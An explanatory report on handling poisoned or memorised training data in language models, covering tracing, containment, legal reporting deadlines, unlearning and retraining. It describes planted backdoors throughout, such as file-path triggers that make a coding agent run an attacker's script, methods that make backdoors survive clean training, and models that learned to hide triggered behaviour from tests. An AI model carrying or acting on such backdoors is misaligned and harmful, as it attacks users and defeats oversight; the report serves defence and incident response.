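A single corpus can affect many models. Suppose a developer trains two base models on the same crawl and fine-tunes each into three assistants. One assistant then writes training texts for a third base model. Searching the developer's records for the name of the crawl would find the first eight models but miss the ninth, which never trained on the crawl directly. A planted preference could still reach the ninth model through the assistant's texts. A backdoor would be less likely to spread this way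 unless some of the texts contained the trigger.

The search should cover training runs still in progress, because pausing one costs far less than repairing a finished model. It should also cover the company's retrieval systems, whose databases may hold copies of the same pages.

Good records make this search much faster. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to track which training data went into each line of models. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, recommends a "software bill of materials" for AI, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and other components in a system. Such a list helps only if it includes the exact version of the corpus, because a crawl made before the planted pages appeared would not contain them.

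A model trained on the suspected documents may not have the fault, so the team should run the prompts that revealed the problem on every related model. It should treat failures to reproduce the problem cautiously, especially when they consist of a few clean answers from a small model. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked far less often in their smallest model than in their largest.

### Containing the fault

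The main choices are to filter what goes in or comes out, to return to an earlier model, and to withdraw the product.

| Choice | Speed | Harm it stops | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hours | Known triggers, passages or claims | Unfiltered outputs, unless the developer logs them |
| Earlier model | Minutes if it is ready to run, otherwise days | The whole fault, if the earlier model doesn't share it | New examples from users; the faulty weights, if the change overwrites them |
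| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | All harm through the developer's own service | New examples from users; temporary files on the servers |

A filter is the least disruptive choice but also the easiest to get around. Blocking an exact trigger may not be enough, because part of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. A filter for memorised text has to catch near-verbatim copies as well as exact ones. If the developer doesn't yet know the trigger, it can filter only the output the backdoor produces, which is feasible for a fixed sentence of gibberish but much harder for subtly insecure code.

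A filter can help an investigation by blocking requests that contain a random-looking trigger and recording the accounts that sent them. Someone who types such a trigger into a chatbot probably planted it or learned about it from whoever did. Withdrawing the product ends this source of evidence. NIST advises response teams to consult their lawyers before delaying containment to watch an attacker, because the attacker may do more damage in the meantime.

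The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. This could make the model reproduce memorised text more often. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9 and gives one wrong token the remaining 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the passage 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about 0.5%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the probability of each correct token to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. The model then reproduces the passage about 54% of the time.

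Returning to an earlier model works only if that model is free of the fault. Two versions released a year apart may have trained on many of the same pages. Before switching back, the developer should run the same tests on the older version and check whether the suspected documents appeared before its data cut-off. An older model may also have security problems that the newer one fixed.

The developer of an agent can often remove the dangerous ability and leave the rest running. If a backdoor makes a coding agent run an attacker's command, withdrawing its permission to run commands stops that harm within minutes. The AI Safety Institute favours this kind of local control because shutting down a whole system can be costly for the businesses that rely on it. This is reasonable when the harmful behaviour needs a particular tool, but removing tools would not stop a model from giving false medical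 advice in text.

All these measures leave the fault in the weights. NIST suggests considering how long a containment measure will last, with examples ranging from a workaround removed within hours to a permanent solution. A filter added in the first days should therefore have an expiry date and a person responsible for replacing it, or the company may treat it as a repair.

### Weights that anyone can download

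A developer that has published a model's weights can't contain a fault by withdrawing them. Removing the files from a public library stops new downloads from that library, but existing copies keep working. People may also have fine-tuned the model, compressed it or merged it with others. These versions have different names and hashes, so a list of the original files won't identify them.

The developer can still reduce the harm. It should keep a private copy of the affected files, mark the public version as faulty instead of quietly deleting it, and ask the library to identify models whose documentation names the faulty one as their origin. It can also publish a test for the fault that works on altered copies, and release a corrected model, though nobody can make users switch to it.

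The developer should also explain what deployers can do in the meantime. A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs or restrict the model's tools, but only if it knows what to look for. Without that information, it has to choose between keeping a faulty model in use and withdrawing its own product.

### A playbook for the wrong kind of data

The Coalition for Secure AI gives sound general advice, but its sample playbook for training-data poisoning would be of little use in a pre-training incident. The playbook, written in a format that security software can run, has two working steps. A program scans a dataset for unusual patterns or labels, and then a person reviews the anomaly scores and confirms how likely poisoning is. By default, the program reads a single CSV file and treats any score above 0.85 as anomalous.

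These defaults may suit a few thousand labelled examples, but pre-training text has no labels to check and fills thousands of files. No threshold is meaningful without a measured false-alarm rate, and in a corpus of billions of documents even a low rate would produce far more false alarms than the person in the second step could review.

The playbook also ends once the reviewer has made a decision. The coalition says in the same framework that every playbook should cover containment, recovery and communication, and some of its other samples include containment steps, but it labels the poisoning sample a detection playbook. A developer could extend the playbook to start from the faulty output, use an index to find candidate documents, identify related models, choose a containment measure and record who needs to be notified. The playbook would also need a separate branch for memorised text,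 which may come from genuine documents.

Some of the detection tools OWASP recommends have a similar limitation. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for triggers in classifiers, not language models. OWASP's recovery options are more useful. They include retiring the model, returning to a known good version, retraining on verified data, restricting the model to limited uses, and temporarily filtering its output.

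The AI Safety Institute bases its approach on how well an organisation can observe an AI system and how precisely it can control that system. It illustrates the need for observation with an invented scenario in which a company acts on wrong instructions from an AI system after a supplier fine-tuned the model on mislabelled data. The developer of the base model says the base model is not at fault, the supplier has no training logs, and nobody can establish the cause. In a better version, the supplier has kept its training records, and an AI program finds the bad data and corrects the model before any person intervenes.

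That ending is optimistic even for fine-tuning, and it would be much harder to achieve for pre-training. The institute lists removing malicious training data as a way to control an incident, but removing the data doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. An automatic correction could also overwrite the faulty model before anyone had copied it.

The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is mainly about prevention, but the records it recommends are also useful after an incident. It describes how attackers can buy expired web domains listed in a dataset and replace the content, for as little as $60 in the case of one large image dataset. If the curator had recorded a hash of each original file, an investigator could check the developer's copy against it. A mismatch would show that the content changed after the curator listed it.

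The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, and correctly say that this can't help a model that has already finished training. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that adding clean data during training may not help much against a simple backdoor either.

More specific official guidance may come from NIST, which is preparing a cybersecurity profile for AI, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. In November 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments on a draft.

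### When the legal clocks start

Several reporting duties could apply to a training-data incident. Each starts from a different event, so the company should record when it received the complaint, reproduced the output, and connected the harm to its model.

| Rule | Who reports | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | The organisation that decides how and why the data is used | When it becomes aware of a personal-data breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
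| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | When it becomes aware of a serious incident | Once a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, under the code of practice | The provider of a model with systemic risk | When it becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
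| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The developer of a frontier model | When it discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A large developer of frontier models | When it determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |

The GDPR is the law most likely to apply to memorisation. It defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. If a model outputs confidential medical records, that would probably qualify. The case is weaker if it outputs an address from a public web page, because it is debatable whether any security failed. The Coalition for Secure AI treats leaks of personal information from AI systems as breaches under both the GDPR and US state laws,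 without making this distinction.

A company that is unsure when the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator began should count from when it reproduced the output and confirmed that the details were real. If it did so at noon on a Monday, the notice would be due by noon on Thursday. The GDPR allows a company to send missing details later, so it doesn't need to have found the source document by then. The company must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. California and New York have breach laws that give businesses 30 days from discovery to tell affected residents.

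Poisoning alone would rarely be a personal-data breach, since planting false claims on public websites doesn't disclose anyone's information. It becomes one if the poisoning creates a backdoor that makes an agent send a customer's files to an attacker.

The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. In its draft guidance on that article, the European Commission (2025) says that Article 55 separately covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include the largest language models.

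The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers poisoned medical advice that injures a patient, but not a backdoor that a developer finds before anyone uses it. Memorised personal data could qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights, but it is less clear that reciting a novel would.

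By signing the EU's code of practice, providers of models with systemic risk undertake to track, document and correct serious incidents, and to report them "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55 applies whether or not a provider signs. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. An intruder's changes to the developer's stored corpus would probably count as a cybersecurity breach, but poisoned comments posted on public websites probably would not. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

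The start dates also differ. Article 55 began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. A provider should therefore check which date applies to its product.

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and sets a much higher threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its critical safety incidents include unauthorised changes to a model's weights that cause death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It is unclear whether poisoning counts as an unauthorised change, because the developer ran the training itself. Memorisation would almost never qualify as a critical safety incident. New York's law is similar but has a shorter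 deadline, and it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

Many serious training-data faults will therefore trigger no legal duty to report, particularly if the developer finds them before they cause harm.

### Whom else to tell, and how much

Investigators should usually notify the curator first, because other developers may be downloading the same corpus. The curator can mark the affected version and search the rejected documents for more from the same source. It should keep a private copy of anything it withdraws, or investigators elsewhere won't be able to check whether their models were trained on it.

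If the documents came from comment sections, the developer should contact the website owners next. The owners may respond by deleting the comments and banning the accounts, so the developer should ask them to save the usernames, dates and connection records first. These records may be the only evidence of who posted the material.

Other developers who used the corpus need enough detail to search their own copies. Hashes of the poisoned documents let them do this without learning the trigger, but an exact hash won't match if their software converted the pages to text differently. Web addresses and crawl dates are more reliable, though anyone who opens an archived copy of the page can read the trigger. NIST notes that sharing such information often benefits everyone involved because the same attack can affect several organisations at once.

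Publishing a trigger early lets people other than the attacker use it. If the developer controls every copy of the model, it can block the trigger and publish it soon afterwards. If the weights are public, the faulty model will keep running in products the developer doesn't know about. But keeping the trigger secret is also risky, because the attacker already knows it and the deployers don't.

A reasonable compromise is to give the trigger privately to the model's hosts and largest deployers, announce publicly that the version is unsafe, and publish the details on a fixed date. Ahmed and colleagues allowed 90 days before publishing their method for extracting books. A shorter wait makes sense if logs show that someone is already using the trigger.

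If a public report includes a prompt that makes a model output someone's memorised address, strangers can use it to find that person. The developer can instead tell the person what the model disclosed and give the prompt only to the regulator. An author whose book a model can reproduce would also want to know, although none of the reporting rules above clearly requires the developer to tell them. The developer should save the test results before adding a filter, because afterwards the author may be unable to get the model to reproduce the passage and would have to rely on the developer's records.

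## Removing the fault and checking that it is gone

A developer can block the faulty outputs, fine-tune the model further, make it unlearn the responsible documents, restart training from an earlier checkpoint, or retrain on a cleaned corpus. Only the last two can produce a model that never trained on those documents, and they are usually far more expensive.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the total is

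6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 18 days. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost nearly $9 million, excluding post-training and testing.

| Repair | Operations | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outputs | No training | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion clean tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
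| Unlearning, with the most generous budget in the tests below | Up to 6.3 × 10²³ | Up to 10% |
| Restarting from a checkpoint 95% of the way through | 3.2 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Restarting from a checkpoint 0.4% of the way through | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 99.6% |
| Retraining on a cleaned corpus | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

### Blocking outputs

An output filter can stay in place after the emergency, but it leaves the fault in the model's weights. Liu and colleagues, who extracted books by fine-tuning commercial models, attribute some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower extraction scores to its output filters, but the model still reproduced over 40% of *Sapiens* in long passages. The models also often produced passages from a different part of the book than the prompt described. For example, 23 prompts produced the same excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*. A filter therefore has to compare each output with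 the whole book, because blocking requests for a particular scene would miss these cases.

To contain a backdoor, a filter should look for the harmful action as well as the trigger. The file-path backdoor built by Hu and colleagues worked on 92.2% of prompts with paths that appeared in the poisoned data and 92.0% of prompts with paths that did not, so a list of known triggers would have been almost useless. But the attack always ended in a command that downloaded a script from the attacker's address and ran it, so the agent's software could refuse such commands or ask a person to confirm them. Checking commands works less well against a backdoor that inserts a different subtle weakness into each program it writes.

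### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean examples affects a backdoor only as a side effect. Let L_b be the model's loss on the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, which is low while the backdoor is strong. After one training step of size η on clean data, it becomes approximately

L_b(new) ≈ L_b(old) − η · (g_b · g_c)

Here g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor almost unchanged. Clean data rarely contain the trigger, so they provide no direct training signal against the backdoor.

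In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove backdoors that they had fine-tuned into models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the bad behaviour stopped appearing in tests but still occurred when the real trigger was present.

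Those models had trained on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training, which an outsider could rarely arrange. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted the poison in pre-training instead. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied two kinds of clean post-training. Three of four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, on up to 100% of prompts. Another made it repeat its private instructions, and a third made it favour certain products or false facts without any trigger. The gibberish attack also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens (about one million) were poisoned.

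The fourth attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and safety training overwrote it. This seems to contradict Hubinger and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues suggest their own models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, since the trigger often made them write incoherent text.

Work published in October 2026 shows that how often a backdoor works after clean training depends heavily on how the attacker planted it. In the 4-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues poisoned, the file-path backdoor rarely worked straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor then worked on 92.0% of prompts. After two further stages of clean training, the figure was 91.3% and then 92.7%. Those results came from poisoned documents that stated the link between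 trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. When the documents instead showed conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the final success rate was only 3.2%.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, report that clean fine-tuning was much more effective against backdoors planted by fine-tuning. In their experiments, a comment in a program triggered the model to send a file of passwords to an attacker. The backdoor initially worked every time. After 3,000 clean training steps, it worked 8% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then changed these rates by at most one percentage point. A plausible reason is that the trigger never appeared during those tasks, so the model was never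 penalised for responding to it.

The two sets of percentages measure different things, because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, while Zhan and colleagues made one attempt per prompt. If a backdoor works 7% of the time on every prompt, it has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.93³²) of working at least once in 32 attempts. A fall from 100% to 7% therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

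Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive clean fine-tuning. They strengthened the backdoor and adjusted the model so that the backdoor's gradient conflicted less with the gradients from benign training. After the same clean training, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked 74% of the time instead of 20%. This attacker supplied the model itself, so the result applies more to downloaded models than to poisoned web pages.

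Continuing pre-training on clean text is also unreliable. Souly and colleagues tried it on three versions of a language-switching backdoor, and all three weakened. But one version that faded faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a developer can't safely use an early decline to predict how much of a backdoor will remain.

Fine-tuning can also suppress memorised text without removing it. Before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, its longest match with any of their 81 test books was 26 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels made the models reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's did. A customer who fine-tuned a repaired model on legal text could therefore undo the repair by accident.

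### How unlearning works

Unlearning tries to achieve the result of retraining at a fraction of the cost. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word only in this sense. If D is the training data and F is the set of documents to forget, the new model should satisfy

distance(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. Because training is partly random, the comparison is between the range of models each process could produce. Much of the work called unlearning instead teaches a model not to give certain answers. A model that refuses every question about a book scores perfectly on many tests of forgetting, but a retrained model would still answer some of them from reviews and general knowledge.

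The simplest method, gradient ascent, is training in reverse. It adjusts the weights θ to raise the loss on the documents to forget:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α · ∇L(F; θ)

The step size α has to be small, because the loss has no upper limit and too much ascent makes the model write nonsense. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes using this method on about 1,000 poisoned examples in models that summarise text. The process ran for at most 50 steps and returned to the previous checkpoint if quality on clean text fell below 95% of its original level. Quality fell by less than 0.006 on a word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. A common variant, gradient difference, also trains on text R that the model should keep, by minimising −L(F) + λ · L(R), where λ sets the weight of R.

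*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a more stable objective, usually called NPO. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of good and bad answers, but uses only the bad ones. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives the loss as

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + rᵝ)

Here r is the probability the model now gives the text being forgotten, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β controls how quickly the updates shrink as r falls. Differentiating the loss gives a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, once the text has become 100 times less likely, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the model almost stops changing.

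Other methods change the model's activations. The best known, RMU, pushes the activations for forbidden text in a random direction while trying to keep those for other text unchanged. Developers can also train the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about the forbidden text.

### Why unlearning often fails

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used in the original training. The models were image classifiers and GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. In the main tests, 1.5% of the training examples were poisoned. Some methods reduced the effects of some kinds of poison, but none matched retraining in every case.

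Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo. Poisoned examples move the weights further than clean ones do, so reversing the change takes more steps. They also move the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the updates from clean data, so training on clean data hardly reverses it. The researchers found support for both explanations in much simpler models, which is weaker evidence about language models. In practice, an investigator would also rarely have a complete list of the bad data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse quickly when the developer has identified less than 80% of it.

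Tests on text and facts have exposed a different weakness. The "forgotten" material often returns after a small change to the model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had supposedly removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data tends to bring back the forgotten content.

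*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 altered versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Modest retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten questions by 27 percentage points for the unlearning method RMU and 30 for a variant of it. Some versions recovered little, but only because the unlearning had ruined their general behaviour, so a model that resists relearning may be broken.

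In other tests, researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten text itself. *BLADE* (2026) reports that two recent methods, including its own, did worse after one pass through that text. This is weaker evidence, since any model would learn something from the text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides a better test by including a retrained model for comparison. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training recovered the text rapidly. The paper's own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining.

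Unlearned information can sometimes be recovered without changing the model's weights. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) finds that many unlearning methods fail once the questioner asks the model to correct itself or refers to earlier conversation. Stronger unlearning helped, but made the model's answers worse.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearned material returns because existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's activations, which further training easily restores, and leave the minor ones largely untouched. The paper proposes targeting the minor directions and reports much less recovery, so the weakness may be partly fixable.

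These failures matter differently for memorised text and for poison. If a developer keeps the weights private and doesn't sell fine-tuning, suppression that withstands varied prompts may be enough to stop users from extracting a passage. It is not enough if the developer has promised to delete the text. It is also not enough if the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune the model and perhaps recover the text.

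Even a small remnant of a backdoor is dangerous, because an attacker needs only to type the trigger or wait for a user to supply it. Unlearning also requires the developer to know which documents or behaviour to target. None of the tests above tried unlearning on a backdoor planted in a language model's pre-training, so the evidence against it comes from fine-tuned models and image classifiers. That evidence is enough reason not to accept unlearning as a complete repair for poison without further proof, but a developer could still use it to reduce the risk while preparing to retrain.

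### Restarting from a checkpoint

A developer with saved checkpoints can go back to one from before the model saw the suspected documents, remove them from the remaining data, and continue training. Whether this saves money depends on when the documents appeared. If n documents are at random positions in the training data, the first appears, on average, after 1/(n + 1) of training. For 250 documents, that is about 0.4%, so restarting from the last clean checkpoint would save less than two hours of the 18-day run.

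If all 250 documents arrived in a single batch 95% of the way through training, the developer would repeat only the last 5%, which would take about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Developers usually shuffle web pages before training, so planted comments are likely to be spread throughout it. This repair is much better suited to documents in a special collection added near the end of training.

A developer might also take the risk of restarting from a checkpoint that was trained on some of the poison. After 40% of training, the model would have been trained on about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 were not enough for their gibberish backdoor. Restarting there on clean data would save 40% of the cost of retraining from scratch. But their study did not test this as a repair, and a different backdoor might need fewer documents.

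Restarting from a checkpoint already trained on the bad data is less risky when the fault is memorised text. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had not memorised inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. A developer who restarted from the end of that quarter without the texts might therefore get a model that can't reproduce them. The model would still have trained on them, though, so this would not satisfy a demand that it never have used them.

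### Retraining on a cleaned corpus

Retraining removes the influence of every document the developer leaves out, but Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that poison remaining in the data can plant the same trigger in the new model. Suppose an investigator finds 80% of the poisoned documents. If the attacker planted 250, the remaining 50 would be too few to create the gibberish backdoor, but if the attacker planted 1,500, the remaining 300 would be enough, and the developer would have spent $9 million without removing the backdoor. The search therefore has to cover paraphrases, rejected documents from the same source, and text written by the faulty model that has since entered the corpus.

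For memorised text, the developer can also remove duplicates. More copies generally lead to stronger memorisation, so retraining with one copy of each document should make extraction much less likely. However, the existing model's weights stay the same, and one copy of each document remains in the corpus. A program that looks for exact duplicates will also miss copies with a few words changed. *Mosaic Memory* found that a fine-tuned model memorised these nearly as well as exact copies.

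The developer also has to search the right collection. Liu and colleagues searched two web corpora, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the passages they had extracted. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match there, but 80 of the 81 books were in known pirated collections. Cleaning only the web crawl would probably have left complete copies of those books in the training data.

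Removing duplicates is a poor defence against poison. In Graf and colleagues' tests, it removed no additional planted comments. Hu and colleagues generated their documents from 10,000 topics and up to 50 styles, so two documents could plant the same rule while sharing almost no sentences.

### Acceptance tests

The first test is to try to reproduce the original failure with the same prompts and settings, on both the finished product and the model without its filters. The number of attempts should depend on how rare the fault was. For example, with 2,500 poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts when they made 32 attempts at each. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a backdoor work at least once, a tester would need about 213 prompts with 32 attempts at each, or roughly 6,800 attempts in total. Testing only the base model would not be enough, because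 their backdoor rarely worked there.

The tester should then vary the prompts. For a backdoor, the new prompts should include parts of the trigger, similar strings, new file paths and triggers placed deep inside a long document. For memorised text, they should include different starting points in the work, longer openings, other editions and conversations with several turns. The tester should also fine-tune some copies of the model on harmless text, compress others to lower numerical precision, and repeat the tests on each copy. If the developer used any of the prompts to make the repair, good answers to those prompts are weak evidence that the fault is gone, so the tester needs a set that the repair team has never seen.

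People who didn't design the repair should do this work, because designers tend to test for the failures they had in mind. They need access to the weights and enough time to invent their own attacks. The choice of measure also matters. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures of forgetting on models known to have trained, or not trained, on certain facts. The most reliable overall was extraction strength, which is based on how much of a text the model needs before it can complete the rest. Membership tests separated the two groups of models well but were unreliable after compression or relearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues also warn against relying on membership tests, because most of the methods that failed to remove the poison in their experiments did well on a standard one.

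The most informative comparison is with a model that never trained on the documents. Without it, a tester can't tell whether a remaining ability came from the documents or from general knowledge, or whether the repair went too far. In one comparison by Dorna and colleagues, the never-exposed model scored 0.31 for forgetting, while models repaired with NPO and gradient difference scored 0.52 and 0.97. Those higher scores did not mean better repairs, because both methods had made the correct answers less likely than they were for the never-exposed model. This gap can itself reveal what the developer tried to remove.

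The same comparison makes relearning tests fair. The tester fine-tunes both models on the forgotten text and calculates

R = gain of the never-exposed model / gain of the repaired model

with R capped at 1. If the never-exposed model's score rises by 0.10 and the repaired model's by 0.40, R is 0.25. The repaired model is relearning four times as much from the same lesson, so it probably still held most of the material.

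At commercial scale, training a twin model without the documents would cost as much as the retraining the developer was trying to avoid. A practical substitute is to train two smaller models, one with the documents and one without, then apply the repair to the exposed model and compare the two. A repair that fails this test is very unlikely to be reliable on the full model, though one that passes may still fail at the larger scale.

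No test can show that a model has no backdoor. An attacker may have planted two triggers in unrelated documents. Removing one could leave the other in place, and testers who don't know about it wouldn't know to test for it. A failed attempt to extract a memorised text also doesn't prove that the text is gone from the model's weights. A developer who declares a model repaired should therefore publish what the testers tried, how many attempts they made and which version they tested, and should repeat the tests whenever anyone fine-tunes or compresses the model.

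## Who answers for poisoned data, and how this differs from ordinary model failures

Asking who is responsible for a poisoned model can mean asking who caused the fault, whose job it was to prevent it, who must pay for the harm, or who deserves blame. These questions can have different answers. Suppose an attacker plants false advice about mixing cleaning products on hundreds of household-tips sites, and a chatbot later repeats it to someone who gets hurt. The attacker caused the fault and deserves most of the blame. The developer was probably best placed to prevent it. A court may order the company that sold the chatbot to pay, even if the company took reasonable care. The site owners also contributed, because the advice reached the corpus through their sites, but they may have done nothing wrong.

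The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to hold a "blameless" review after an incident, which looks for what failed without accusing anyone. This is a sensible way to find the cause, since engineers who fear punishment may leave out their own mistakes. But it doesn't settle who should pay or who deserves blame, and a company should not cite the review as a finding that nobody was at fault.

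### Invented facts, poisoned models and memorised passages

Most language model failures involve no attacker. A model that invents a court case, for example, has generated a plausible continuation that happens to be false.

| | Invented fact | Poisoned model | Memorised passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's deliberate act | None | Yes, usually before training | None needed, though someone may extract the text on purpose |
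| Parties involved | Developer, deployer, user | The same, plus the poisoner, site owners, the curator and any fine-tuner | The same as for an invented fact, plus the curator and the text's author or subject |
| Delay before discovery | Often minutes, if the user checks | Possibly years, if the trigger is rare | Until someone supplies the right opening |
| Who holds the evidence | User and deployer | Site owners, curator, developer and deployer each hold a part | The author has the original, the developer has the corpus |
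| Who is harmed | Whoever relies on the answer | Users, people the attacker chose, and the developer | The author or subject, who may never have used the model |

Users can guard against invented facts by checking answers, and developers warn them to do so. An attacker with a backdoor can choose when to use it and whom to target. A backdoor that affects one conversation in a million can therefore do more harm than an invented fact that affects one in a thousand, so a developer can't judge the danger from an average error rate.

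Companies may also send a poisoning case to the wrong people. The Coalition for Secure AI lists data poisoning as a security vulnerability but lists nonsensical and unsafe outputs as performance failures. Such an output is often the first sign of poisoning, so a company that assigned incidents by these categories could give the case to engineers who have no reason to look for an attacker or preserve evidence.

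The developer of a poisoned model is both a victim and a source of harm to others. Its position is like that of a baker who unknowingly buys contaminated flour, except that the developer collected the data itself, from strangers who made no promises about it. Being a victim gives the developer a claim against the poisoner and reduces the blame it deserves, but doesn't reduce the harm to customers. It also stops being an excuse once the developer knows about the fault and keeps selling the model.

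### What each party could know and do

The poisoner knows the trigger and the purpose, but not which models will learn the behaviour or who will set it off. Someone who hid a trigger in file paths to hurt one company, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, would also harm any stranger whose file paths happened to contain that company's name.

A website's owner can see which accounts posted the comments and when, but has little reason to suspect that an odd comment is part of a backdoor. Owners can require accounts, remove spam and keep their logs for longer. The law requires little more of them. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts that don't know about illegal content, and Section 230 in the United States generally prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher of its users' comments. An owner who deliberately serves poisoned data to crawlers is a poisoner and can't rely on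 these protections.

Curators can compare crawls and notice patterns that no single site owner could. But many give their corpus away and can't know which models will use it. It is reasonable to expect a non-profit curator to keep good records and give prompt warnings, but much less reasonable to expect it to pay compensation.

Developers have the most control. They choose the sources, hold the corpus and checkpoints, and are usually the only ones who can retrain the model. They can't read billions of documents, but they can decide whether to train on text from anonymous commenters. Someone inside the company needs to be responsible for that decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and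 assurance. Without such an assignment, the data collection and model testing teams could each assume that the other is checking for poison.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model knows its own data but not the original corpus. It can contribute to a failure without being careless, because clean fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. It can also introduce poison itself. Minnich and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code, so a company that downloads either from an unknown account has less excuse than one that gets them from the original developer.

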